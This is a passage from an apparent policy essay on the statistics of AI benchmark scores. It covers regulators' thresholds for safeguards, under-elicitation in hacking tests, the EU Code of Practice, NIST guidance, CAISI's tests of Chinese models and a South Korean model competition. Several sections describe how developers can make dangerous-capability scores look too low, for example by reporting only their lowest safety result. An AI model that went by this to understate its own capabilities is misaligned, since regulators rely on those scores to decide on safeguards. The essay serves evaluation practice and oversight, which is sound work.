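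The savings rise in a straight line with the true score, so the agency needs only the best single forecast. The uncertainty matters if the agency could pay for a better test first. There is about a one in four chance that the true score is above 83%, the point at which the model is worth its price. Averaged over all possible true scores, even a perfect test would be worth only about $35,000 to the agency.

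Now suppose a regulator has a test of 50 hacking tasks, and experts believe that a model with a true score above 50% could help unskilled criminals do serious damage. A new model scores 40%. Extra safeguards would cost $2 million, and leaving them out would cost $100 million if the model is over the line. The regulator should require them when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

where p is the chance that the true score is over the line, L is the damage and C is the cost of the safeguards. Here C / L is 2%. The standard error is 6.9 points, so if the regulator has no prior view, p is about 7%. The expected damage is about $7 million, more than three times the cost of the safeguards, although the model is probably below the line. Acting when p exceeds 2% is the same as acting when the upper end of a one-sided 98% interval crosses the line, and in this case the upper end is 54%.

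The two decisions differ because of their costs; the same statistics apply to both, so a regulator with a sound prior should use it too. If similar models average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, shrinkage lowers the forecast to 37% and p to 1%, and the safeguards are no longer worth their cost. But this conclusion is fragile, because if a poor test setup had lowered the model's score by just five points, p would be back to about 7%.

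Selection can also make scores too low in safety testing, because a developer wants a low score on a hacking test. Suppose the limit is 50% and a model's true score is 52%. The model has about a one in three chance of scoring below 50% on one set of 50 tasks, and about a 70% chance of doing so at least once on three separate sets. If the developer reports only the lowest result, the next score is likely to be higher because of regression to the mean.

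One objection to using the upper end is that it penalises short tests. By the Wilson interval, a model that fails all 10 tasks on a test could have a true score as high as 28%, compared with 4% for a model that fails all 100 tasks on a longer test. But this gives developers a reason to run longer tests. A more serious objection is that L is usually a guess, and a regulator who guesses too high will restrict many harmless models.

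### Why a safety test can understate a model

Testers under-elicit a model when their prompts, tools or limits keep it from showing what it can do. Testers may have only a few days before release, while users have months afterward to find better methods.

A small change to the prompt can affect a model's score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated an open-weight model from a Chinese company in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On three mathematics tests, the model scored between 95.5% and 98.6% with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and 5% to 10% lower without it. The prompt is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level.

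Limits on length can have a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on ExploitBench under the turn limit and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, so a regulator with a 10% threshold would have reached opposite conclusions about the same model from the two scores.

The number of attempts also matters. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The leading models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

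One success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 40% for the true success rate. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once at a true rate of 10%, and a chance of over 99% at a rate of 40%. The best result of many attempts describes an attacker's position quite well, because an attacker may need only one successful break-in, though it can mislead a buyer. Attacks are easier in the simulation in some ways, since it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

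Some developers already allow for repeated attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported flexible limits on output in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests of weapons-related knowledge, Anthropic reported the share of items on which the model succeeded at least once in five attempts.

Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on the decision being made. CAISI and UK AISI turned off the outer safeguards on American companies' models to measure the models' full hacking ability, since a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. A buyer, by contrast, needs the score of the public version, including its refusals.

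### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which they can meet by following the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

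The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists ways a developer may show that a result is sound, including "large enough sample sizes", measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. These are examples, so a developer could choose others. The chapter sets no minimum number of test items.

The duties on elicitation and uncertainty are firmer. The full text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits signatories to these steps:

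- They must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what likely misusers could manage.
- When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for uncertainties such as under-elicitation, later gains in capability and the past accuracy of similar assessments.
- They must give test teams enough computing power for reruns, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.
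- They must have independent outsiders test the model too, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or they can't find anyone qualified.

Signatories to the Code also send the EU's AI Office a report with all the relevant test results, an account of how they elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report every six months and log the changes. The report contains much more than a launch table, but the public gets at most a summary. These duties cover only tests of serious risks, so a developer can follow the Code fully and still publish the best of six coding scores without mentioning the other five.

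A new model can meet one condition of the exemption for similarly safe models by chance. The condition is that it scores no higher than the old model on a set of quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If the new model is really three points better on one of them and the paired standard error is 2.6 points, it will still score no higher about 12% of the time. A lucky high score for the old model also makes it easier for later models to qualify. Requiring this result on several benchmarks makes an accidental exemption less likely, and signatories must allow a wide margin for measurement error, but the chapter doesn't specify how wide.

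### Guidance from NIST and its partners

In January 2026 CAISI, part of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who run automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the guidance as voluntary and says it can also inform procurement. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a test measured.

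The NIST draft mainly treats the number of attempts at each item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models, point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model always fails the same 30% of tasks, its owner can give those tasks to someone else, but the owner can't plan around failures that fall on a different 30% each time.

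A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. NIST analysed the answers of 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An agency that awards a contract to the "significantly better" model therefore needs to specify in the tender which accuracy it means.

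NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This can show whether more questions or more attempts at each question would make a score more precise. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both logic questions and word problems about tables. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent between attempts, but their success varied more from question to question. More attempts would therefore reduce uncertainty more in the logic score, and more questions would reduce it more in the table score.

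The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in ten jurisdictions including the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, gives the most specific advice on selection. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators run several trials per item, report uncertainty and, where possible, calculate in advance how many items they need. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and use separate items for tuning the setup and for the final score.

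As a rule of thumb, the network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score. On a 198-item test, this leaves only 40 to 59 items, and a score of 85% would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 2.5 on the full test. The network also advises evaluators to check for a faulty setup by comparing a few exploratory results, perhaps on two to five items, with the developer's score. So few items could reveal a setup that breaks the model completely, but not one that lowers its score by 10 points.

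### CAISI's tests of new models

CAISI's own work shows why a buyer needs more than a rerun. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results and had reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so the gap is unlikely to come from CAISI picking benchmarks by their results or configuring the model badly.

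The table compares V4 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's results had suggested it matched. All the scores are CAISI's.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 1 |
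| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

V4 did worst on the two tests whose items are not public, a pattern that contamination or tuning would produce. But it was also far behind on the hacking test, which is public, so it may be weaker at long tasks that need tools. The mathematics tests could hardly have shown a gap, because both models scored close to full marks.

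The figure of eight months also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It treats the chance that a model solves a task as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. It then finds the values that best fit all the results, giving each of five subjects equal weight. The single hacking test therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. Other weights would give a different lag, and DeepSeek's individual scores could all be accurate even if the impression they gave was too favourable.

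CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points) and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% (standard error 4.0 points). The 19-point gap is about three times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI during procurement.

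### A national selection in South Korea

South Korea's government has been choosing between domestic developers in a competition for national foundation models, and used the Artificial Analysis index in its second-round assessment. 서 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, an iNews24 news article, that Motif Technologies' Motif 3 had the highest index score of the entrants, 47 points. The government still eliminated it based on the overall assessment. A dispute followed over "benchmaxxing", or tuning to the test.

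The result shows that the index did not decide the competition by itself, but not whether Motif had tuned its model to the tests. The model could have scored high on the index and poorly overall because of tuning, or because the overall assessment used different criteria. To find out, the government could have run every finalist on new items of the same kind and checked whether Motif 3's score fell further than the others'. With only a few finalists, one private test set would have been enough.

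The dispute grew in September, after GPT-6 Astra's flat result on the index. Critics took the result as a sign that the index failed to measure real progress, and some called for changes to the third round. The result is weak evidence against the index, because Astra's losses on some tests offset its gains. Some of the praise that the score seemed to contradict also came from OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University made the more modest point that benchmark results will always differ from practical usefulness, so governments should not rely on them too heavily.

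A better reason for caution is that a public index can change at any time, as this one did the day after Astra's launch. A government that uses one in a competition should fix the version in advance and test all entrants on it.

### Four possible rules

Disclosure is the cheapest reform, since developers already have the information and would mostly spend staff time providing it. A government could require any developer that cites a score in a bid to give the number of items, the number of runs, the settings it tried and a dated log of revisions. Such a log would have shown which figures had changed in Astra's launch table, which readers could otherwise learn only from archived copies of the page.

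Governments should first require developers to report how many settings they tried, how many test items they used, and how many times they ran the test. The main objection is that nobody outside the company can check the number of settings. A developer could call nine of its ten attempts debugging, which would make an honest rival that reported all ten look worse. The numbers of items and runs are easier to check, especially if the developer must hand over its item-by-item results. Even a doubtful count of settings is useful, because a rough count is enough to correct for choosing the best result.

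Labelling launch-day scores provisional until someone reruns the test would cost more. Simple question sets are cheap to rerun, but ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $359,000 in total. The label might also stay on almost everything, since outsiders so rarely repeat a developer's tests. And removing it could give false reassurance, because a rerun repeats any luck or contamination in the items. The label makes more sense for a score that a government is about to act on, as in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and explained that the model's overall rating had a wide interval because it came from one benchmark of 41 tasks. (Arena uses a similar tag for early ratings.)

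Held-out test sets address the problem that remains after reruns. GSM1k cost $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem, and harder tasks written by specialists would cost more. The agency in the earlier example should pay no more than $35,000 for a test, so it would never commission one alone, but six such agencies could justify the cost together. This is a good argument for public funding. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

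The main objection to a held-out set is that, because it is secret, outsiders can't check it for the kinds of faulty tasks that OpenAI's audits found in public coding benchmarks. The funder could let independent reviewers inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish old items as it replaces them. It would have to replace them regularly anyway, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its developer.

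Finally, a government can set a date for reassessment when it makes the first decision. A buyer could sign a short contract and renew it only if the model does well enough on new test items. A regulator could let a precautionary restriction expire unless later tests support it, which would limit the harm from a false alarm. Reassessment means paying for a second round of testing, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The European code partly allows for this by waiving the six-monthly update if a more capable model is less than a month away. It also requires an early update if better tools or more computation materially change what the model can do, which is a better reason to revisit a safety decision than a set date.

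Reassessment works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because no regulator can recall a model once people have copied it. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Those 11 days were less than half of the European code's suggested testing period. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on 23 July. Tests after the weights are released can only help defenders prepare, so a regulator who wants to act on the upper end of the interval has to do so before the release.
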